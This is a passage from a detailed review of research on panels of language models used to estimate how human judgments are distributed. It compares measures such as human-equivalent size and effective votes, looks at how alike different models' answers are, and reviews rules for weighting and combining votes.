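On MNLI this is 1 − 0.454 − 0.333 = 0.213, so the guess is worth 0.454/0.213 = 2.13 people. The 32 models are worth 2.30. The guess is worth only 1.04 people on SNLI and 0.50 on αNLI, because people agree more on those two parts and an even split is therefore further from their answers.

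Li and colleagues also tested a partly different panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each judged toxic or not by at least 50 people. This panel was worth only 1.49 people, or 1.55 after a correction for chance variation in the human tallies. The errors they report for smaller panels imply that J is about 0.352 on these comments, so always guessing an even split would be worth about 2.4 people and would estimate the human shares better than the full panel did.

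The choice of comments favours the even guess, because the researchers sorted comments into five bands by the share of people who found them toxic and drew equal numbers from each. An evaluator also can't learn from the even guess which answer most people would give, but usually can from the models' votes.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a similar measure for a single model that simulates survey respondents. In one of their examples, 40% of people would answer yes, but 60% of the model's simulated answers are yes. The margin of error around the model's estimate includes 40% when there are only a few simulated answers, but no longer does once there are about 18. Further answers only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

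Huang and colleagues use questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers for which the margin of error, widened by a fixed factor, is still reliable. They treat this as the number of people the model is worth. It isn't interchangeable with J/E, which compares average squared errors and involves no margin of error.

### Reconciling the two counts

For their own panels, Li and colleagues calculated effective votes as well as human-equivalent size:

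| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Human-equivalent size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 | 1.49 |

Li and colleagues' 32 models had fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine on all three parts of ChaosNLI. Their average error correlations must have been about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's models. The 32 models are mostly newer, so this may be another case of better models sharing more errors, but the two panels also differ in other ways.

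The two rows of the table measure different things. The number of effective votes depends on whether models miss the majority answer on the same items, not on how far the vote shares are from the human shares. Thirty-two copies of one model have one effective vote, but if that model gives the majority answer on a yes/no item where people split 90/10, the copies are worth nine people as an estimate of the human shares.

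The effective-vote count can also be lower than the human-equivalent size. Kohli applied the effective-votes formula to ten human answers per item, drawn at random from the ChaosNLI distributions. By definition, ten random people have a human-equivalent size of ten, but the formula gave them 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on αNLI. People's departures from the majority answer are correlated too, since everyone is more likely to depart from it on a divided item.

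Even a panel that behaved exactly like ten random people would therefore have only about four to six effective votes on these datasets. Kohli's panel should be compared with that range rather than with nine. Its 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes are still well below that range, so the models share more errors than people do.

A panel can add little accuracy, as Kohli concludes, and still match human shares better than an average single model, as Li and colleagues found. In the larger study, the panel's majority was right on 68.6% of MNLI items, while the best member was right on 72.0%. On αNLI the figures were 93.0% and 93.5%. The panel was more accurate than its best member only on SNLI, with 86.5% to 85.3%. On MNLI, pooling still roughly doubled the human-equivalent size compared with an average member, even though one member was more accurate than the panel.

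This is possible because a minority vote can improve the shares without changing the majority. In the worked item, changing the panel's vote from unanimous to 7–2 raises its human-equivalent size from 2.1 to 11 but leaves its hard label unchanged.

### Diverse errors need not cancel

Li and colleagues also measured how varied the 32 models' errors were, and found them as varied as those of 4.2 randomly chosen people on MNLI and about 6.5 on SNLI and αNLI. These figures are 1.7 to 1.9 times the human-equivalent sizes, so the panel's errors were more varied than its match to human shares would suggest.

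One reason is that the diversity index squares the similarity between two models' errors, so it treats opposite errors like identical ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four yes/no items on which people split evenly. In one panel of four models, two answer yes, yes, no, no, and the other two answer yes, no, yes, no. The panel's "yes" shares are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%, so the panel is wrong on the first and last items.

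In another panel, one model answers yes, yes, no, no and a second gives the opposite answers. The other two are also opposites, answering yes, no, yes, no and no, yes, no, yes. Every item gets two yes votes and two no votes, so the panel's shares match people's exactly. Both panels have the same diversity index, but the squared error is zero for this panel and 0.25 for the other.

A panel with a higher diversity index can have a larger error even when its models don't make opposite errors. In another constructed example, no two models have negatively correlated errors and every member's error is the same size, but one panel's diversity index is 14% higher than another's and its squared error is 25% larger. The index also ignores the size of the errors, which explains why it predicted the match so poorly on αNLI in the earlier comparison of smaller panels.

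Adding a model can therefore increase diversity but worsen the match to human judgments, or reduce diversity but improve the match. Li and colleagues checked about 54,000 ways of adding a fifth model to a panel of four on each part of ChaosNLI. They counted only changes that were at least 1% in each measure and appeared in both halves of the items. Diversity and match moved in opposite directions in 3.9% of cases on MNLI, 0.6% on SNLI and 2.1% on αNLI. These conflicts generally became rarer as panels grew. An evaluator who has human answers can avoid the problem by measuring distributional error directly.

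### One hard label per model

The main results in both ChaosNLI studies use one hard label per model at a temperature of 0, so they leave out any variation in a model's answers. On a yes/no item where 60% of people say yes, a model that always says yes has a human-equivalent size of 1.5. If it said yes in 80% of a large number of runs, its human-equivalent size would be 6. The panel that Russo and colleagues tested on Reddit dilemmas did better at a temperature of 1 than at 0, so collecting repeated answers from each model could raise the human-equivalent size of some panels.

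In Kohli's check at a temperature of 0.5, the correlation between models' errors stayed about the same. But effective votes don't measure whether averaging many runs of each model would bring the shares closer to people's, so the check doesn't rule this out. Extra runs would change little for models that nearly always give the same answer.

The evidence also comes from classification tasks, most of which have only two or three options. With two options, any two models that both miss the majority answer must give the same answer. More options give models more ways to differ, but Kim and colleagues still found far more agreement than chance on questions that mostly had ten options, so extra options alone don't make models' errors independent.

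## Pooling open-ended answers

When people answer in their own words, a few answers are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A panel can match such a distribution only if its members give different rare answers.

### Words that begin with F

The word-listing study by Qiu and colleagues tests this directly. It uses recordings of 106 native English speakers who had one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they could. They averaged about 17 words each and said 476 different words in total. The most common was "fun", which 34 people said, but 201 of the words came from only one person each.

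Qiu and colleagues gave the same task to 34 models in 45 configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration answered 106 times, once in the role of each participant. The prompt gave that person's age and education. It also gave their number of correct words, because in pilot tests without this number the models listed far too many. For the main comparison, the researchers kept the 21 configurations that stayed close to the requested number every time. These produced between 62 different words, from a Grok model, and 226, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is fewer than half as many as people produced.

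Newer models were often narrower, and Claude 4 Sonnet produced only 74 words. Reasoning reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count from 226 to 137, but GPT-5.2's count rose from 139 to 158 as its reasoning effort increased.

More runs would not have closed the gap. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next word will be new is the share of words that have appeared only once. For people this is 201 out of 1,790, or 11%, so each additional person would add about two words to the list. For the Grok model it is 8 out of 1,787, or 0.4%, so it would add about one new word every 13 runs.

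### The ensemble test

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of models would be more varied:

1. For each of the 106 participants, they gathered the lists that models had written in that person's role. They used 33 configurations and dropped any list that was more than five words too long or too short, which left 29 to 33 lists per participant.
2. They picked one of these lists at random for each participant. This gave 106 lists from a mixture of models.
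3. They counted the different words in the 106 lists.
4. They repeated the draw 1,000 times.

| | Different words | Different words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble, average of 1,000 draws | 179 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble, highest draw | 214 | 0.12 |
| Average of the 21 configurations | 117 | 0.07 |

Every draw from the ensembles had fewer different words than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. The ensembles also used common words more heavily than people did. In Qiu and colleagues' fitted curves, the tenth most common word appeared about an eighth as often as the most common one for people, and about a twentieth as often for the ensembles.

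Qiu and colleagues conclude that pooling failed to increase diversity, which is true in comparison with the best model. But the ensemble's average diversity is about 50% above that of the 21 configurations, and only two of them beat it. This comparison is rough because the ensemble also drew on 12 other configurations. Still, pooling beat the average member but not the best one, as often happened on closed questions. Here, though, even the best member's diversity is very far from people's.

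### How overlap limits the number of different answers

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between the models' vocabularies. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words two models shared by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Overlap averaged 0.74 across all pairs of models and 0.90 between Anthropic models.

Suppose ten models know 100 words each. How many words they know together depends on how they overlap:

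| Ten models with 100 words each | Overlap between two models | Different words in total |
|---|---|---|
| No two models share a word | 0 | 1,000 |
| All share 74 words, and each has 26 that no other model has | 0.74 | 334 |
| Each has a random 100 of the same 135 words | 0.74 on average | 135 |

Nine extra models add only 35 words to the first model's 100 in the last row, but 234 in the middle row, even though the overlap between pairs is the same in both. The number of added words therefore depends both on that overlap and on whether the words outside the common core differ from model to model.

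High overlap is not a fault in itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared 197 of its 226 words with people, an overlap of 0.87, which is higher than the average between two models. Yet it left out most of the words people used, since those 197 are only 41% of them.

### Where models go when they avoid the obvious answer

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Parikh could then pool the answers by counting exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named. In older surveys that asked American students to list members of a category, 31% named oak first when the category was trees.

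For 14 categories, Parikh also treated the 105 models as a panel, giving each model one vote for its most frequent answer. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% among people. The variety in the models' votes was equivalent to 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people. The panel's top answer matched the most common human answer in only five of the 14 categories.

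When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. Models almost never gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. These results fit ten models drawing on the same 135 words much better than ten models each with its own list.

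Asking for unusual answers increased variety only a little. An earlier panel of 44 models named 4 different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one, but 44% of the answers to the second request were durian.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the students answered around 2004 and listed as many items as they could, while the models gave one. The students were also less varied than the models when naming a country, since 66% of them named the United States, which the models named in two of 820 answers. But the students were more varied in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh compared, and the gap is too large for the difference in procedure to be a likely explanation.

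### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers usually compare them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this method on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In their main analysis, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. The researchers warn that an ensemble may not be truly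 diverse if its members have similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and a format. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so the similarity at the lower end of the range between models is about the same as that between answers with different ideas.

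Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs from the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

The two groups also disagree about the models' metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from the original project. They found a river in 90% of the answers, weaving in only 3%, and many other comparisons in the rest. Both findings are about as bad for a panel, since one answer dominates either way. But the river is an old human metaphor, and neither group measured how many people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues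 tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests, such as listing uses for a fork, to 102 people and seven models from different developers. The models' answers resembled one another more than people's did, as in the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues. Prompting the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

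Embeddings may exaggerate how alike models are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on a scale where 0 is the similarity of two random answers from the whole study and 1 is the similarity of two answers from one model to the same request. Different models scored 0.91 by embeddings but 0.34 on one measure of shared wording. A sentence-by-sentence comparison, which agreed better with human ratings of meaning, gave 0.81. Meaning matters more than wording for estimating what people think, and the models were still very similar in meaning.

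The same study found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike on most measures, while different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. If this continues, pooling will add more to what a single model offers, but the pooled answers won't necessarily be closer to people's, because models can grow further apart without giving the answers that people give.

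### How much human writing a pool reaches

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how many human answers a pool of models covers. They counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer was close enough to it by embedding distance. The pool had ten configurations, with five open models each run at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. They compared its coverage with that of an equal number of answers from people.

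| Share of human answers covered | Uses for a rope | Lists of ten unrelated words | Harry Potter fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's answers | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Average configuration | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| Best configuration | 62% | 67% | 55% |
| Mix of all ten, same number of answers | 56% | 68% | 54% |
| Mix of all ten, ten times as many answers | 74% | 79% | 69% |

The mix again easily beat the average configuration, but it did not reliably beat the best one. It covered less than the human sample, even with ten times as many answers. The test may understate what mixing can do, because half of the mix came from the lower temperature, at which the models covered much less. All five models are also fairly small.

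The gap was largest for unusual answers. On the rope task, the best configuration covered 70% as many answers as people did overall, but only 41% as many among the least typical 30%.

The model that gives the widest range of answers can differ from one request to another. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 models and scored each set by its number of different answers, weighted by quality. On one dataset, the best model overall scored 23.8% of the maximum, and splitting the 50 answers between the top two models raised this to 25.6%. Using whichever model did best on each request gave 33.0%. On another dataset, splitting the answers between two models lowered the score slightly. Any good answer that differs from the others raises the score, whether or not people would give it, so these scores don't measure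 closeness to a human distribution.

### Why models share their answers

If models learn their favourite answers from text that all developers use, adding models from more developers will help less. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics to teach it the format. The model then favoured a single comparison for each of four of the five topics tested, although none of these comparisons had appeared in the 30 metaphors.

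The researchers next added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor matched the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. The model didn't start using food metaphors, such as "time is a sandwich". In a separate test on time, it used the food metaphor only after the researchers added five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the model already has.

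Parikh found something similar in four models that had not yet had this training. When shown about six of the most popular answers in each category, they ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But later training can matter too. One of these models never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts when asked to pick any word, but said it 14% of the time after instruction training. "Serendipity" was also the most common answer among the 105 models, at 46%.

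### Why yes/no questions are easier

A model that disagrees with the others on a yes/no question can give only one other answer, so even an accidental "no" can bring the panel's split between yes and no closer to people's. On an open-ended question, the dissenting models must also differ from one another to match the range of people's answers.

Suppose 30% of people give one common answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over 70 rare ones. In a panel of ten models, three give the common answer and seven don't. If the evaluator records only whether each answer is the common one, the panel's distribution matches the human distribution exactly.

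If the evaluator counts every answer separately, the result depends on which answers the seven give. If they all give the same rare answer, the squared error is 0.48, and the panel is worth about two people. If they give seven different rare answers, the error is 0.06, and the panel is worth about 14. Parikh's results suggest that real models are closer to the first case, for much the same reason that a large panel can have few effective votes.

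Squared error also gives little weight to rare answers. The seven different answers miss 63 of the 70 rare ones, but those 63 add only 0.006 to the error. An evaluator who wants to know which rare answers people give should therefore count how many of them the panel gives. An evaluator who needs only broad categories can group the answers first. Grouping restores some of the advantage of a closed question but hides whatever the panel missed within each group.

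## Choosing members, weights and the rule for combining votes

Anyone who runs a panel must decide which models to include, how much each one counts, and how to combine their answers into one result. Most of the research on these choices comes from people who wanted the right answer or ranking, and some of their methods make a panel's vote shares less like people's.

### Mean, median and majority

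In the kidney scenario where the nine models chose patient A in about 50% of runs on average, four models favoured A and the other five chose A in at most 20% of runs. The median model therefore chose A in at most 20% of runs, and a majority vote selects patient B by five models to four.

The mean estimates how the models' answers split, the median describes a typical model, and the majority vote picks a single answer. If the four models that favour A chose it in only 60% of runs, the mean would fall to about 32%, but the median and the majority vote would stay the same.

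When every model gives a hard label on a yes/no item, the median is the majority vote. It turns both a 5–4 and a 9–0 vote into 100% for the winner, so only the mean keeps the minority's share. The guarantee that a panel is never worse than its average member also applies only to the mean. If 80% of people say yes but two of three models say no, the individual models miss the human share by 0.60 on average, the mean by 0.47, and the majority vote by 0.80.

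### Panels built for verdicts and rankings

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised the use of panels to evaluate chatbots. Its Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) replaces one large judge, such as GPT-4, with several smaller models from different families. In tests on six datasets, PoLL outperformed a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less of the bias that comes from relying on one model.

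Later papers disagree about the details. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) mentions two voting functions, while *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes the rule as an average of scores. Kohli says the panel was compared with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. The panel also did worse than Claude Haiku alone on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, according to *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024).

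Zhao and colleagues instead let every model vote. Their council of 20 models wrote 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts, replied to all of them, and judged the replies. Each judge compared every reply with one from a fixed reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders. The researchers combined the votes in three ways: by majority, by a rounded mean, and by counting every vote separately.

The resulting ranking separated 74% of pairs of models with a majority vote, 75% with the rounded mean and 91% with separate votes, compared with 53% for an average single judge. Two models count as separated if the confidence intervals around their scores don't overlap. Some of the gain from separate votes may be false precision, because the judges' votes are correlated.

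For nine of the models, the researchers also collected 1,343 ratings from 102 people. The council's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. One judge, DBRX Instruct, matched that correlation on its own, but its ranking separated far fewer pairs of models.

A panel can rank models correctly even when its shares are badly wrong. Suppose 60%, 55% and 45% of people prefer three models' replies to the reference, and the panel's shares are 95%, 80% and 10%. The rankings are identical, but the panel's shares are off by 35, 25 and 35 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted to reproduce the human ranking, not the distribution of preferences.

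Agreement with individual people can be misleading too. In the council study, the council's majority vote agreed with people 54.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 51.9% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the council represents people better than people do, because always giving the majority answer scores higher than matching the human split, as in the earlier reward calculation.

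### Guarding against a broken judge

Acharya and colleagues worry about judges that fail outright. A model may return text that the software can't read, which is then recorded as a row of zeros, or it may give every reply top marks. When a panel averages scores, a single bad score shifts the result in proportion to its distance from the other scores' average.

The RoPoLL method replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models' scores. Each model pulls the result towards its own score with equal strength, however far away it is, so a minority of extreme scores can't move the result arbitrarily far. When judges rate only one quality, this is the ordinary median. If three judges give 3, 3 and 0, the mean is 2 and the median is 3. When judges rate several qualities at once, the geometric median can also reduce the influence of unusual combinations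 of scores. If most judges rate a reply at about 2.5 out of 5 for two qualities, a judge that gives it 0 and 5 is an outlier, even though both numbers are on the scale.

To test this, Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight models score replies from three benchmarks, formed panels of three, and replaced up to half of the scores with bad ones. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random minimum and maximum values, one panel's root-mean-square error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. When they replaced no scores, the geometric median's error was usually about 1% larger than the mean's and never more than 6.4% larger.

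That protects someone who wants one score per reply, with little downside. But the error was the distance from a single reference score, so it doesn't measure the effect on the spread of opinion, where the downside is much larger.

With hard labels, a vote for the first of three options is the vector (1, 0, 0). If seven of nine models choose that option and two choose the second, the seven pull the geometric median towards (1, 0, 0) with a strength of 7, and the other two can pull it away with a strength of at most 2, so it is exactly (1, 0, 0). Whenever more than half of the models agree, the geometric median equals their vote and the other votes have no effect. For the item with h = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this reduces the panel's human-equivalent size from about 11 people to 2.

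The geometric median also distorts closer votes. If the nine models split 4–3–2, the mean is (0.44, 0.33, 0.22), but the geometric median is about (0.74, 0.16, 0.10).

Vote shares don't need this much protection from broken models. One broken model among nine can change an option's share by at most one ninth, because its vote for that option must lie between 0% and 100%. Unreadable answers are also rare when the options are fixed. Li and colleagues had six in 96,000. The RoPoLL study had a higher rate of unreadable answers, at 0.6% and 3.4% on two benchmarks and 33% for the smallest model on one of them. An evaluator can detect these failures directly and ask again, without penalising models for unusual opinions. A model that gives the same answer to every item is harder to detect from a single item, but a few hundred items make the pattern easy to see.

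### Weighting by accuracy or reliability

Giving better models more weight sounds like an obvious improvement. Kohli tried three versions on the nine-model panel:

| Accuracy of the combined answer | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
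| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Weighting votes by accuracy had almost no effect because the members' error rates on MNLI ranged only from 28% to 36%, which made the weights nearly equal. The five least accurate models had a combined weight of about 3.3 and the four most accurate had 2.8, so the four could never outvote the five. On MNLI, the weights could only break ties, and just 11 of the 1,000 items were tied. Such similar weights would also have barely changed the panel's vote shares.

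Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method for combining human annotators' labels, doesn't need to be given any correct answers. It estimates the answer to each item, uses those answers to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, then uses the error rates to improve the answers, and repeats. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another given the true answer, but these models don't.

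The method estimates the probability that each answer is correct, not the share of people who would give it. Suppose nine independent models are each right 70% of the time on yes/no items, and six answer yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. That makes the probability that yes is correct 93%, although only 67% of the panel chose it.

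The third version gives more weight to models whose errors are less correlated with those of the other models. It had the best results on three datasets and the worst on αNLI, and Kohli considers it unstable. With nine models there are 36 correlations to estimate, and small errors in those estimates can change the weights a lot.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to moral judgments. Their models read summaries of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas and scored each from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it was under five moral theories, such as utilitarianism. The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable under each theory, and estimates what scores each model tends to give in the two cases. Models whose scores clearly separate the two cases have more influence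 on the consensus.

This makes the consensus far more extreme than the models' scores. With the figures that Yuan and colleagues report for four models, a dilemma that all four mildly approve, with scores of 0.6, has a probability above 99% of being acceptable if both verdicts were equally likely to begin with.

The researchers also retrained outlying models to agree with the consensus. Llama 2 13B had diverged most on deontology, the view that morality consists of duties and rules. They adjusted only the model's internal representation of the word and a small added output layer. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement with the consensus, rose from 38 to 59. When they tried this with a panel of four Llama models that agreed on little, agreement fell.

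To show that their weighting was useful, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. The fake model's scores were so extreme that a simple average followed them more closely than it followed any real model's scores, while the weighted consensus hardly changed. This is an advantage over averaging, but the study had no human answers to compare with, and "reliable" here means in agreement with the other models. A model that reflected a view held by 40% of people would get little weight if no other panel member shared that view, and retraining the model would remove the view from the panel.

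### Weights fitted to human shares

An evaluator who has human answers for some items can choose the weights that bring the panel's shares closest to the human shares. These weights can be very different from weights based on accuracy.

Suppose people split 60/40 on half of the yes/no items and 90/10 on the rest. Model A always gives the majority answer. Model B gives the majority answer on the 90/10 items and the minority answer on the 60/40 items, so it matches the majority half the time. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the weighted share for the majority answer is w on the 60/40 items and 1 on the 90/10 items. With w = 0.6, the panel matches the human split exactly on the 60/40 items, but it is off by 0.1 on the 90/10 items whatever the weights are.

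Model C gives the majority answer on the 60/40 items and the minority answer on the 90/10 items. If C replaces B, the best weight for A becomes 0.9. B and C are both right half the time, so any rule based on accuracy gives them equal weight. The standard rule for independent voters gives both zero weight because they do no better than chance. Weights fitted to human shares give B 40% and C 10%, because B gives the minority answer on the items where people are more divided.

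For any two models, the weight on the first that minimises squared error is

w = (E₂ − M) / (E₁ + E₂ − 2M)

where E₁ and E₂ are the models' average squared errors and M is the average product of their errors, all measured on the "yes" share. For A and B, E₁ = 0.085, E₂ = 0.185 and M = −0.115, so w = 0.300/0.500 = 0.6. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best choice is to use one model alone.

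The formula works well with small human samples because chance variation in the human tallies adds the same amount, on average, to E₁, E₂ and M, so it cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. An evaluator can therefore collect a few answers on each of many items instead of a hundred answers on each of a few items. If the panel has many members, though, fitted weights are likely to become as unstable as Kohli's correlation weights.

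No weights can help when all the models agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that happened on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

### Choosing members

Li and colleagues found that the natural way to build a panel, picking the most accurate models, did not produce the most accurate panel. They tested every possible panel of five (201,376 panels) and of seven (3,365,856 panels) from their 32 models, on each part of ChaosNLI and on the toxic comments. In all eight cases, at least one other panel was both more accurate than the panel of top models and more varied in its errors.

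An evaluator doesn't need to search millions of panels to improve on the top models. Li and colleagues also looked only at panels that differed from the top-accuracy panel by one or two members. Among those that were more accurate, they chose the one with the most varied errors. This reduced distributional error, measured as squared error, by 10% to 25%. For panels of five, the human-equivalent sizes were:

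| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate models | 2.13 | 2.49 | 2.77 | 1.18 |
| After at most two swaps | 2.55 | 3.26 | 3.08 | 1.52 |
| All 32 models | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 | 1.49 |

On MNLI and the toxic comments, five well-chosen models came slightly closer to human judgments than all 32 did, though on the toxic comments even those five did worse than always guessing an even split. On SNLI, the five models with the highest individual accuracy were equivalent to fewer people than an average random five, which the earlier calculation put at about 2.8 people.

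The five most accurate models on MNLI included three versions of Moonshot's Kimi. The search replaced one of these and a Qwen model, ranked second and fifth, with GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked 18th and 24th. The new members individually matched human judgments less closely, but they shared fewer errors with the rest of the panel. This reduced the panel's error about nine times as much as their larger individual errors increased it.

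These gains are probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. When the best panel is picked from several thousand candidates, part of its lead will be due to luck. The accuracy gains in particular are small, at 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

In a separate check, the researchers used half of the items to search for panels whose members made different errors, then measured those panels on the other half. The full panel's diversity index was 4.2 on MNLI and 6.5 on both SNLI and αNLI. The selected panels scored 0.69 higher on MNLI and 0.66 higher on SNLI, but only 0.04 higher on αNLI. Even this test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers also used the second half to choose the panel size.

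There is some evidence that the choice of members reflects more than luck. The search added Claude Haiku 4.5 on three of the four datasets and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three parts of ChaosNLI. The same low-ranked models would be less likely to recur if the swaps were only fitting noise.

Kohli's results on removing members also suggest that a strong model can be redundant. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Six of the nine possible removals raised it, though most of the changes were under one point. Removing Llama 4 Scout, only the sixth most accurate model, reduced the number of effective votes more than any other removal. Kohli didn't report how removals affected the distance from human shares.

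Taking one model from each family doesn't seem to help much, though it is an easier rule to follow. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-model panel, because the chosen models fail on the same hard items. Li and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing thousands of nine-model panels at random, with and without a limit of one model per company. The limit raised the median diversity index by about 2% on SNLI and αNLI and made no difference on MNLI.

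Li and colleagues place their search alongside two other papers on balancing diversity and capability. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, select members by how much information each one adds to those already chosen. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, measures how much of a majority vote's gain comes from capable members and how much comes from diversity. Both papers concern the accuracy of a panel's answer, so an evaluator who wants to match human shares should instead choose members by distributional error and hold out some items for a final test.

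### Letting the models talk first

Everything so far assumes that models answer separately. They could instead read one another's answers and argue before voting, which sometimes improves accuracy on factual questions.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models vote privately on 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When the models disagreed, each received the others' votes and reasons, and they debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36% of the dilemmas before the debates and 95% afterward.

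The researchers measured how strongly each attribute, such as being human or being young, affected the models' choices and compared this with its effect on people's choices. The average difference was 0.209 for the models' private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions. The difference rose most in choices between humans and animals, from 0.03 to 0.37. People usually spare humans, but the models did so far more rigidly after the debate. On age and gender, the group decisions were closer to people's choices than the private votes were.

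The comparison is flawed because it sets 5,000 individual votes against 1,000 group decisions. If four of the five models always spared the human, 80% of the individual votes and 100% of the group decisions would favor humans, even without debate. A majority vote taken without debate would have been a better comparison.

After debate, Qwen's own difference from people rose from 0.11 to 0.32, but two models moved slightly closer to people, and the average rise across all five was only about 0.04. Todorov and colleagues also found that the models ended up with nearly identical preferences. So most of the 0.106 rise for the pooled votes seems to come from losing the disagreement that had made them closer to people's votes than the average member's were.

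This is one study with one set of models, and people who debated the same dilemmas might also have come to agree more. But an evaluator who wants vote shares should at least record each model's private vote before any discussion, because a unanimous verdict doesn't show how the votes were originally split.

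## What disagreement among models says about disagreement among people

An evaluator who has recorded each model's private vote may want to learn two things from them: which items divide people, and how large the division is. Votes can be a good guide to the first and a poor guide to the second. Take three invented yes/no items and two panels of ten models:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
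| People who say yes | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Panel A's yes votes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Panel B's yes votes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Panel A ranks the items perfectly by how contested they are, but its shares are off by 30, 20 and 10 percentage points. Panel B's shares are closer on average, off by 20, 0 and 20 points, even though it can't rank the items at all.

### Fourteen coding tasks

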